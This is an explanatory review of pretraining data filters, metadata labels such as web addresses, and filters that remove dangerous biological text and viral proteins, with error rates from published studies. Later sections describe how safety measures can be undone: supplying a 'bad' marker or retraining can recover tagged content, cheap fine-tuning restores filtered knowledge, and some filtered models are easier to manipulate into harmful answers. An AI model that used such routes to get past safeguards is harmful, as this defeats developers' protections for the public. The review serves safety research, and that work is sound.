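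The filter therefore also favours some of the good examples over others. Nait Saada and colleagues split one set of these examples into ten groups by score. With stricter filtering, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom group, which resembled ordinary web text. The top group was closest to the benchmark questions.

They then compared filtering with training on the good text directly. Real sets of good examples are usually too small to train on, so they made a large one by filtering the web with a set called OpenOrca and keeping the top 20%. A model trained on this text answered 50.1% of benchmark questions correctly. When they instead used the text as the good examples for a second filter and trained on the top 1% it selected, the score rose to 53.8%. This could simply mean that a strict filter beats a loose one, because the "good"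 text was itself a fifth of a web crawl. The choice of examples still matters. Filters built from ARC-Easy's own questions did best on ARC-Easy, and one built from mathematical web pages did worse once it became too strict.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the filter scores measure quality. They damaged some documents by shuffling the tokens and trained models on mixtures with different amounts of damage. Models trained on cleaner mixtures were usually better at predicting even the more damaged mixtures, as one would expect if clean text is easier to learn from. Training on text with high filter scores had no such general advantage. They conclude that the scores mostly capture similarity of style or subject.

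Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style directly by having Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change the presentation but keep the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more. In a separate test of 26 subject areas, the average rose in every one. For roughly 6% or 7% of the documents (the paper gives both figures), FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have rejected the original but accepted the rewrite.

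Not all of this is error, because FineWeb-Edu's instructions reward coherent writing and the rewriting may have made some pages better for teaching. The classifier also takes in at most 512 tokens, so it probably scores a long page by its opening, which would favor a rewrite that gets to the point sooner. The researchers didn't try another style for comparison or train a language model on the extra pages. Their result shows that presentation alone can raise a page's score above the cutoff, but not how much that harms a model.

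Despite these criticisms, trained models show consistent gains. In the table below, the FineWeb-Edu models come from Penedo and colleagues and have 1.7 billion parameters. The Arabic models come from AlOtaibi and colleagues, and the Chinese and Spanish models come from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026). The Arabic, Chinese and Spanish models each have about a billion parameters.

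| Filter | Benchmark | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, English | MMLU | 33% | 37% |
| FineWeb-Edu, English | ARC (school science) | 46% | 57% |
| Educational filter, Arabic | Average of 10 | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| Multilingual filter, Chinese | Average of 13 | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| Multilingual filter, Spanish | Average of 7 | 36.4% | 38.6% |

The Arabic gain of 0.7 points is small, only about twice the standard deviation of scores from repeated runs on the same Arabic corpus (0.35 points). The English gains on exam questions are too large to dismiss, but a filter that favours school subjects would be expected to raise scores on benchmarks that test them. The filters do help with these tests, but a high score from a filter is poor evidence that a page is accurate, well written or useful for anything else.

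### Whose text the filters drop

A filter that favors a certain style removes more of the text by people who write differently. Dodge, Sap and colleagues documented an early case in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, a Google web corpus whose builders had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. This filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it identified as White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

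In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the type of classifier that OpenAI had used to filter GPT-3's training data and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to get high scores. The scores didn't track the factual reliability of news sources or the literary acclaim of books. Both studies measured which text the filters remove, not how the filtering affects a trained language model.

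Penedo and colleagues measured an effect in trained models. They compared the perplexity (lower is better) of their model trained on FineWeb-Edu with that of one trained on the same web text before the educational filter was applied.

| Text | Without the educational filter | With the educational filter |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from an online archive | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
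| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filtered model predicts research papers better than the unfiltered model does, but it predicts every kind of informal writing in the table worse. Perplexity nearly doubled on White-aligned tweets and grew by a factor of 2.3 on African American English, which was already much harder for the unfiltered model. That is an extra 1.0 and 1.2 bits of surprisal per token. Most of the increase therefore comes from the loss of informal text in general, with a smaller additional effect on African American English. The comparison doesn't show whether the filtered model would give speakers of that dialect worse answers.

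It is debatable whether the filter wrongly dropped this text. A casual tweet doesn't teach school subjects, so a low educational score can be correct. A developer makes a mistake by treating that score as a general measure of how much a model can learn from a text. For a model that has to understand how people talk to each other, the tweet may be more useful than another page on photosynthesis.

Developers now apply the same methods to other languages, often with fewer good examples. Turki and colleagues tested whether a classifier can judge a language it wasn't trained on. They trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, using chats, exam questions and similar material as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. Its ranking of French pages had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by a classifier trained on French. A model trained on the French text that the Nordic classifier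 selected had a slightly higher average benchmark score than one trained on the French classifier's selection.

This could help languages that have too little good text to train their own classifier. But Turki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the classifiers detect something like clear reasoning or only the formatting that the good examples share across languages. If it is formatting, a filter could drop valuable local writing in many languages because it doesn't look like a chat or an exam, and benchmarks made of exam questions probably wouldn't show the loss.

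## What happens when the model is trained to read the labels?

In metadata conditioning, the model learns to use the label as well as the text to make predictions. Labeling errors can therefore make the labels less useful during training and mislead anyone who later uses them to steer the finished model.

### A web address before each document

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the idea with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put each web page's domain name above its text, so a Wikipedia article began with "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line. They trained the model to predict only the document's own tokens, because training it to predict the domain name as well had slightly lowered its benchmark results in early tests. For the last 10% of training, they left out the domain names so that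 the model would also work on ordinary prompts. This last stage is necessary because a model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training.

With the last stage included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach that average. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points each for models with 3 and 8 billion. Each figure comes from a single run. When the team repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different data, the average varied by about 0.1 points, but full runs probably vary more.

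A user can also put a web address in front of a prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive posts. Most of the 7.3-point gap between the two addresses therefore comes from the improvement with the trivia address.

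The web address can be made up. Gao and colleagues invented addresses to suit the benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. These addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but raised the ordinary model's by only 0.1 points. Starting from Wikipedia's address also made the MeCo model's freely generated text much less toxic.

### What a wrong address would change

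To find out why the addresses help, Gao and colleagues trained further models with other labels in their place.

| Label before the text | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Full web address | 56.8% |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6% |
| Domain name for the most common 2% of domains, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3% |
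| Domain name for the most common 0.2% of domains, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |

In the random-string test, every page from the same domain carried the same string, so the labels still grouped the pages but had no meaning of their own. The model gained as much as it did with real addresses. The researchers conclude that addresses help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

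The rows with "unknown" test the effect of missing labels. When only the most common 0.2% of domains kept their names, about 58% of the data had no real label, yet the model kept most of the gain. The version with more labels scored 0.1 points lower, so differences this small are probably due to chance.

None of these runs used false labels, so their effect has to be inferred. When someone uses the model without a label, its prediction of the next token x from the preceding text c amounts to an average over the possible labels d:

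P(x | c) = Σ_d P(d | c) P(x | c, d).

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to explain conditioning. Suppose a database error swaps the names of the trivia site and the imageboard throughout the corpus. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so predictions made without a label should hardly change. But supplying a label selects a single term, which is now the wrong one, so a user who asked for trivia would get imageboard posts.

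Random errors weaken the grouping. Suppose 90% of the pages on a cooking site are recipes, compared with 1% of pages in the whole corpus. If a fault replaces one label in five with the label of a random page, then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 72.2% of the pages under the site's name are recipes. If the fault affects every label, the share falls to the corpus-wide 1%. The label then carries no information, and the model can at best learn to ignore it. At MeCo's scale, the model would probably lose about the one point that good labels had gained.

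An error can also give many sources the same label, like the supplier's default year of 1899 in Google Books. This merges groups that should be separate. Labels such as "org" also group together a huge number of sites, and training with them gave about half of the gain.

The closest experiment to one with corrupted labels is *Metadata Shaping* (2021), though it doesn't measure what false labels do during pretraining. It describes adding category tags for the people and things mentioned in a text, then replacing some of the true tags with random words. The aim was to improve the results of BERT, an older language model, on particular tasks after pretraining. When task scores were compared with the model's uncertainty, the version with only random tags was an outlier.

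### Labels that state a fact

A random string can replace a web address because few users need to know what the address means. A date or country label is different because it states a fact that may determine the right answer. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, trained a small model on nineteenth-century British newspapers with the year before each passage. They then hid the pronoun in a sentence about "her Majesty". With the year 1860 in front, the model filled in "her", and with 1810, when George III was king, it filled in "his". Misdated newspapers would weaken this connection between year and pronoun. If enough passages from Victoria's reign were labelled 1810, the model would fill in "her" for that year as well.

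*MAPLE* includes a similar test for places. Its benchmark pairs 1,700 questions that have different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. The researchers measured how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries when the prompt changed. For models with 3 billion parameters, the rate was 24.1% after training with place labels and 21.4% after training without them, although the prompt named the country for both models. At 1 billion parameters, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%.

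Most of the ability to switch answers therefore came from the prompt and ordinary training. In a separate comparison of how well the models predicted news text, the web address alone gave nearly the whole benefit, and adding the country changed little. A wrong country field next to a correct address may do little harm, because the address usually reveals the location, but the researchers didn't test contradictory fields.

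### Fine labels and coarse labels

Two 2025 studies from the Swiss university EPFL compared several kinds of label on the FineWeb-Edu corpus. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with labels on about 90% of the text throughout training. In the first study, Fan and colleagues found that only full web addresses sped up training. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

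The second, *Beyond URLs*, added more detailed versions of the labels that had failed. The coarse quality label was a whole number from 3 to 5, and the fine one was the classifier's raw score multiplied by ten. The coarse subject label was WebOrganizer's topic and format, and the fine one was a description of each page written by a language model.

| Label before the text | Average on nine benchmarks |
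|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

Only the fine-grained labels helped. This fits MeCo's result for short written topics, which were also detailed. A likely reason the quality score helped is that FineWeb-Edu's classifier calculates it from the text, so similar pages tend to get similar scores even when those scores are wrong. That consistency may be enough to group the pages usefully. Accuracy to a tenth of a point can't be the reason, because the classifier often fails to match even the whole-number grade a large model would give.

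The last row complicates this explanation, since labels with no information gave about two thirds of the gain from fine quality scores. The researchers found that the trained model gave the five tokens different amounts of attention for documents of high, medium and low quality. It had apparently learned to use them to store its own estimate of quality. Some of the benefit of a label may therefore come from the extra tokens, whether or not the label is right.

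Adding a second label didn't increase the gain. In the second study, adding the fine quality score to the web address didn't improve the final result over the address alone. In the first, adding the coarse score to the address lowered the average from 47.8% to 46.1%, which is worse than with no label. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two labels gave conflicting signals, because the groups that the model forms from addresses may not match the quality grades. If so, two accurate labels can interfere with each other, and a developer who sees a drop can't assume that one of them is wrong.

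The second study also placed labels after the text and trained the model to predict them. Fine topic labels again gave 47.3%. A wrong label probably matters more when it comes after the text, because the model is trained to predict it as the correct answer.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the MeCo result. Their version averaged 46.7%, the same as ordinary training, and they point to differences in the data, the model and the testing software. Their corpus had also passed a strict educational filter, which may have left less variety for domain names to explain. The two groups agree that web addresses can help, but a developer can't assume that a particular training recipe will produce the gain.

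### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

The gain Fan and colleagues found from web addresses also depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. Addresses raised the average from 46.7% to 47.8% with five examples, but only from 46.7% to 46.9% with none.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a much stronger version of this pattern in artificial data. They generated sequences of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. A label could reveal the first choice, the first three or all five. Half of the training sequences had the label, and the rest had blanks in its place. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled sequence and measured how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

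| Choices revealed by the label | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The equation for predictions without a label explains the collapse. The model must infer the grammar from the prompt, P(d | c), and then continue according to that grammar, P(x | c, d). A label in the training data makes the second step easier to learn but gives the model less training in the first. After five symbols, the models trained with the two most detailed labels identified the grammar no better than chance. A longer prompt contains enough information to make up for this, so the model can benefit from what it learned about the second step.

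The results can all be true if detailed labels group the training data better and hurt performance only when a prompt is too short to show which group it belongs to. This could explain why the most detailed labels helped in the web studies. Five choices specify an artificial grammar completely, whereas a web address doesn't determine most of a page's content. A few lines of English also reveal a lot about the kind of page they come from, and prompts with five worked examples are long.

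When Higuchi and colleagues tested their models without labels, the average next-token loss was almost the same for all of them. A developer who tracked only that average would miss the failure on short prompts. Blanking the labels on half of the training sequences didn't prevent this failure, so MeCo's unlabelled last stage may not fully protect a model that has to answer short questions.

### Learning more from some sources than others

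If a label regularly accompanies useful text, the model may start to learn more from any text with that label. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning language models (training them further on a smaller dataset). They used random strings as tags, one of which marked text that helped to predict other text in the dataset. When they trained the models further on new text, the models made more use of the text with that tag.

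In his own summary of the work, Krasheninnikov gives the example of a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a 4chan post stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. If Wikipedia's statements had been useful to a model elsewhere, it would absorb the first definition more strongly. Krasheninnikov adds that this can happen even when the new text isn't useful, as long as it shares features with text that was.

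A wrong source label may therefore be worse than a missing one. If a page of invented medical advice enters the corpus under the name of a reliable encyclopedia, the model may learn the advice more thoroughly than it would have under the page's real address. The experiment supports this mechanism, but it used artificial data in fine-tuning, and none of these studies measured the effect of misattributed pages in pretraining.

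A source label may also help a model use its limited capacity well. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many bits of knowledge models stored after training on biographies of invented people. With enough repetition, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. When the training text contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, they stored 20 times less useful knowledge, even though they trained on each useful fact 100 times. Putting a special token before the biographies increased the amount stored. The paper compares this to adding a domain name to a web page.

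The marker in these experiments was always right and separated only two sources. In a real corpus, errors would matter more because junk outnumbers useful text. Suppose there are seven parts of junk to one part of useful text, and the marker is on all of the useful text and, by mistake, on 10% of the junk. The marked text then has 0.7 parts of junk for every part of useful text, so 41% of it is junk. The marker would still be informative, since junk makes up 87.5% of the whole corpus, but it would be a much less clear signal of which text the model should devote its capacity to.

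### Labels that mark harmful text

Developers can use the same method to control a model's behaviour. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored each sentence or line of the training text. They put a "good" marker before segments that reached a threshold score and a "bad" marker before the rest. They trained the model on both kinds, then prompted it with the "good" marker. According to Castillo and colleagues, the model produced less undesirable text, even when given prompts designed to provoke it, and kept its performance on other tasks.

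Raising the threshold puts more harmful segments under the "bad" marker but also more harmless ones. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a corpus are harmful, and the scoring program catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 5% of harmless sentences as bad. About 85% of the sentences marked as bad would then be harmless.

| Of 100,000 sentences | Marked "good" | Marked "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 900 |
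| Harmless | 94,050 | 4,950 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.11% | 15.4% |

A model that reproduced these proportions would write harmful sentences about a tenth as often under the "good" marker as without markers, even though 85% of the "bad" text is harmless. The 100 missed harmful sentences matter more than the harmless ones marked "bad", because the model learns that they belong to the kind of text its users will ask for. If the program misses harmful sentences at random, the reduction applies to every type of harm. But if it always misses one type, such as politely worded threats, all of those sentences go under "good", and the model will write them about as often as it would without markers.

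False alarms can also be systematic. A tagger that relied on the list of "bad" words behind Google's C4 corpus would mark 94% of documents in White-aligned English as "good", but only 58% of those in African American English. The model would still learn the dialect because tagging keeps text that a filter would remove, but it would also learn to associate the dialect with "bad" text and would write it less often in normal use.

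Castillo and colleagues extended the method from two markers to 844. They divided documents into short segments and used a second language model to detect features of each one, such as its subject or tone. Their own model receives these features through a separate channel, so misleading text in the prompt can't change them. But the separate channel doesn't correct labels that were wrong from the start.

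Their attempt to steer the model with plain descriptions shows that a label's name can be a poor guide to its effect. The researchers first chose features whose written descriptions resembled the behaviour they wanted, then compared this choice with settings derived from examples of the behaviour. The similarity was only 0.03, on a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A learned correction raised it to 0.41. Some of the mismatch may come from the method of comparing descriptions, but the result supports the inference from MeCo's random strings that a model can learn from labels whose names don't reliably tell a user what they do.

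Labeling dangerous text, however accurately, doesn't stop the model from training on it, so the model may learn a correctly tagged recipe for a toxin as well as any other recipe. The tag affects when the model is likely to produce the recipe, but someone who can supply the "bad" marker or retrain the model may still get it out. According to Castillo and colleagues, Maini and colleagues (2025) therefore combined harmfulness tags with filtering out some material, rewriting some and adding examples of refusals. These other measures could partly offset a wrong tag, unless they all rely on the same classifier as the tags and so make the same mistake.

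## How accurate are the filters that remove dangerous material?

Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge can't rely on tags, so before training they use filters to find and remove the dangerous documents among several hundred million. Researchers have published few error rates for these filters, and a later paper attributes one of those rates to the wrong part of the filter.

### A keyword search followed by a classifier

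*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter in enough detail for outsiders to check. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The filter targeted text on research topics related to biological weapons. This text is fairly harmless in itself and stands in for material too dangerous to study openly.

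The filter has two stages, because running even a small language model on every document takes a lot of compute. First, a program searches each document for terms from a long list of technical vocabulary. Only 8.42% of the web documents contain enough of these terms to raise concern, and the rest go straight into the corpus. The flagged documents go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each one is to contain the dangerous material the filter is meant to remove. The classifier processes whole passages, so it can distinguish documents that share vocabulary but differ in subject. The developer drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

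Building this filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. About two thirds of that computation went into producing labelled examples with larger language models, and less than a third into running the classifier. These estimates leave out the keyword search, which takes very little computation.

### Labelling a subject and labelling a danger

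The labelled examples started with two collections of research papers that other researchers had assembled for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. One has 24,453 papers on the biology topics in the test, including papers that its questions draw on. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology. The labels therefore show whether a paper deals with a sensitive topic, not whether it would help someone cause harm.

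Both collections consist almost entirely of scientific papers, whereas a web corpus also has news stories, lecture notes and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms. They also added papers on other subjects as harmless examples and had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 web documents that the keyword search had flagged. Only 6,485 of the 67,517 target examples used to train the classifier came from the web, and those were labeled by Llama rather than an expert.

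A document's subject is easier to label than its danger because the subject shows in the words. Two people will usually agree that an article is about viruses, but whether it is dangerous also depends on what its reader already knows, what else is easy to find and what the reader intends, none of which is in the text. For example, a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can use the same laboratory method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI risks, lists this dependence on context among the difficulties of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would have to decide how to classify such ambiguous material, but they avoid the problem by using the WMDP benchmark to define their target.

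### Where the 44% figure comes from

O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword search, used without the classifier, had 44% precision at 98% recall and removed over 8% of the training data. They trained some models on data filtered this way, dropping every document that the search flagged. When they added the classifier with a threshold of 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, attribute the first three figures to the classifier and the removal of over 8% of the data to its low precision.

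They measured the 44% precision on a test set of 30,330 labelled documents, of which 10,809, or 36%, belonged to the target category. Precision would be much lower on the web, where such documents are rarer. It also depended on which harmless documents were in the test set, and rose to 58% without the web documents that Llama had labelled.

At a recall of 98.21%, the keyword search finds 9,821 of 10,000 target documents and misses 179. Those 9,821 make up 44.02% of everything it flags, so it flags 9,821 / 0.4402 ≈ 22,310 documents, of which about 12,500 are harmless.

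The paper's counts also allow a rough estimate for ordinary web text. Llama classified 74,865 of the flagged web documents and placed only 8,538 of them (11.4%) in the target. The estimate, in the second column below, assumes that Llama's labels were correct, that the documents it classified were representative and that recall was the same on the web.

| For 10,000 target documents | Labelled test set | Web text (estimate) |
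|---|---|---|
| Precision | 44% | 11% |
| Target documents removed | 9,821 | 9,821 |
| Target documents missed | 179 | 179 |
| Harmless documents removed | 12,500 | 76,000 |

On this estimate, the target makes up about 1% of the web corpus, and the keyword search alone removes another 7.5% that is harmless.

The assumption about recall is the weakest. Llama judged only documents that the search had already flagged, so the test can't include any web document that the search missed. The only documents in the test that the search could have missed were scientific papers or rewritten ones, from the same collections that supplied the list of terms. Recall may well be lower on web pages that discuss the same topics in plainer language.

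O'Brien and colleagues' table of precision and recall covers only the keyword search. At the 50% threshold, the full filter removes 0.94% of documents, which is mildly encouraging because it is close to the estimated 1% that the filter should remove. But the filter could remove the right number of documents and still choose the wrong ones. Its classifier also learned partly from Llama's labels, so it may share Llama's mistakes.

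One source of systematic error is the length of a document. The classifier can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it scores a long document in pieces, and the filter drops the whole document if any piece exceeds the threshold. Suppose each harmless piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of wrongly removing a document with n pieces is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

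which is 1% for a short web page and 18% for a textbook with 20 pieces. Even a correct alarm can waste a lot of good text if the rest of the book is harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes this argument for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

### What removal did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on the unfiltered corpus and on several filtered versions. They used WMDP's biology questions to test for the knowledge the filters were meant to remove. They asked the questions in two formats, one that showed the model all four possible answers and one in which it scored each answer without being shown the others. Random guessing would give 25% in both.

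| Filter | Target knowledge, all answers shown | Target knowledge, answers scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword search and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the model couldn't compare the answers, filtering reduced its score to about the level of guessing. The higher scores when it could compare them may come partly from clues in the answers. Three other models had chosen the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 original questions without seeing the questions themselves. The researchers left those questions out of the test, but subtler clues may remain.

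Adding a classifier to the keyword search reduced the number of harmless documents removed, while letting the model learn little more of the target knowledge. In the final stage of training, which used more scientific text, the keyword search alone removed 9.36% of the documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. The classifier would have spared more harmless documents if the team hadn't set its threshold very low to avoid missing target documents. Removing harmless documents had little measurable effect on general ability. The apparent gain from the two-stage filter comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The team warns that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

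Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topic. The filtered models resisted this much better than models given safeguards only after pretraining. Other researchers have typically undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened them, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores on questions about the topic.

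This resistance has limits. A later study of protein models, discussed below, estimates that the computing for one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. Finding suitable text is probably the larger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also answer questions about the target when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search for the missing information.

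The results may not extend to filters that target behaviour. Maini and colleagues, and another team that filtered toxic text, found that after safety training the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can become rude or overly compliant without any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. If so, filtering helps most with the material that is easiest to label.

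### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. They had no labelled documents for comparing filters, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless examples were the model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark by a version of the model without the usual safety training.

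Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, classified these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team ran the small classifier on everything and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

Adding the better-scoring classifier made the filter worse. A model trained on the data that passed the two-step filter did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and because harm may be too subtle to define in written instructions. A simpler cause may also be that, if Sonnet reviewed only the documents the small classifier had flagged, it could only return documents to the corpus, including some that taught the model the dangerous material.

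The team therefore used the small classifier alone. At one threshold, the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry, biology and programming, showed no significant loss. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search removed 42% of the advantage when the answers were visible and all of it when they weren't. The two studies used different models and data, so the gap can't be attributed to the filters alone.

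Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the kind of information the team wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but the flagged documents can't show what the classifier missed. The post doesn't report precision or recall for real documents, or how much of the corpus the filter removed.

A classifier's errors can also distort the evaluation of a model trained on the text it filtered. *DETER* (2026), a study of removing medical knowledge, used the same classifier to select the training text and to divide the web pages used for evaluation into medical and other text. If the classifier repeatedly labels one kind of medical page as non-medical, those pages stay in the training data and are left out of the medical test. The model could then appear to know less about medicine than it does. The researchers acknowledge this risk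 and also tested the models on outside collections.

### What developers disclose

By 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the results.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, is only slightly more informative. It states that Reflection filtered out sexual content and removed or redacted personal data. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work, so the company doesn't claim to have removed text about weapons. The section on safety filtering gives no error rates, although the report gives them for its PDF filters. Those rates are easier to produce because people can agree on whether a page is blank. To publish a comparable rate for dangerous text, a developer would first have to define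 danger and then have experts label a sample.

### Filters that depend on a database's labels

Some developers of biological models filter by the labels that came with their data instead of judging each item's content. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which can be written as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters, and researchers use them to study how proteins work and to design new ones. Because such models might also help someone design a dangerous virus, the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left many viral sequences out of the training data.

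Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this kind of filter on a public database of nearly 50 million proteins. Each protein's record has a code for the organism it came from. Their basic filter looks up this code in a separate catalogue and removes the protein if the catalogue lists the organism as a virus. The filter doesn't check the protein itself, so a virus protein stays in the training data if its record mistakenly has the code of a non-viral organism.

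| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The broadest filter partly compensates for wrong codes because it also removes proteins that resemble viral ones, regardless of the organism listed in the record. However, for each protein labelled as viral, it removes more than four others. Most of those may be labelled correctly, since viruses and other organisms can have related proteins.

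As with text, a general category was easier to apply than a judgement about danger, which required more manual correction. To define a group of especially dangerous viruses, Maiwald and colleagues matched official control lists to the catalogue of organisms. They had to add nine entries that the program couldn't match and remove one false match. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. The broad label "virus" didn't depend on these corrections.

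These corrections don't show how often the recorded organism is wrong. The team doesn't estimate that rate, and people are more likely to notice mistakes about well-known human viruses than mistakes about obscure viruses.

The filters affected the models selectively. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations change a protein. Removing all viruses from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. The effect was generally larger in bigger models, but each result comes from a single training run.

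In a model with 650 million parameters, filtering out only some virus families mainly affected predictions for those families. If missing labels left a whole family in the data, the model would therefore probably keep most of its ability with that family. Even correct labels don't make the protection permanent, because fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored most of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even in the largest model, and most of the relevant data is public.

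### When "safer" doesn't mean "safe"

A developer can also misread an inherited safety label in later training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for teaching models to give safe answers, each prompt has two answers, and annotators marked the safer one as "chosen". A common form of safety training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other one. This works as intended if the chosen answer is safe, but when both answers are harmful, the chosen one is too.

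In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of both answers in 43,452 of these pairs. The model judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 16.0% of the data. They trained their models on cleaned data, so the results don't show how much harm the discarded pairs would have done.

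The judge seems accurate enough to support the main finding. In a separate check on 200 answers from other tests, its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 mismatches it had labeled an unsafe answer safe. If its errors were similar here, the true share of unsafe chosen answers would be higher than measured.

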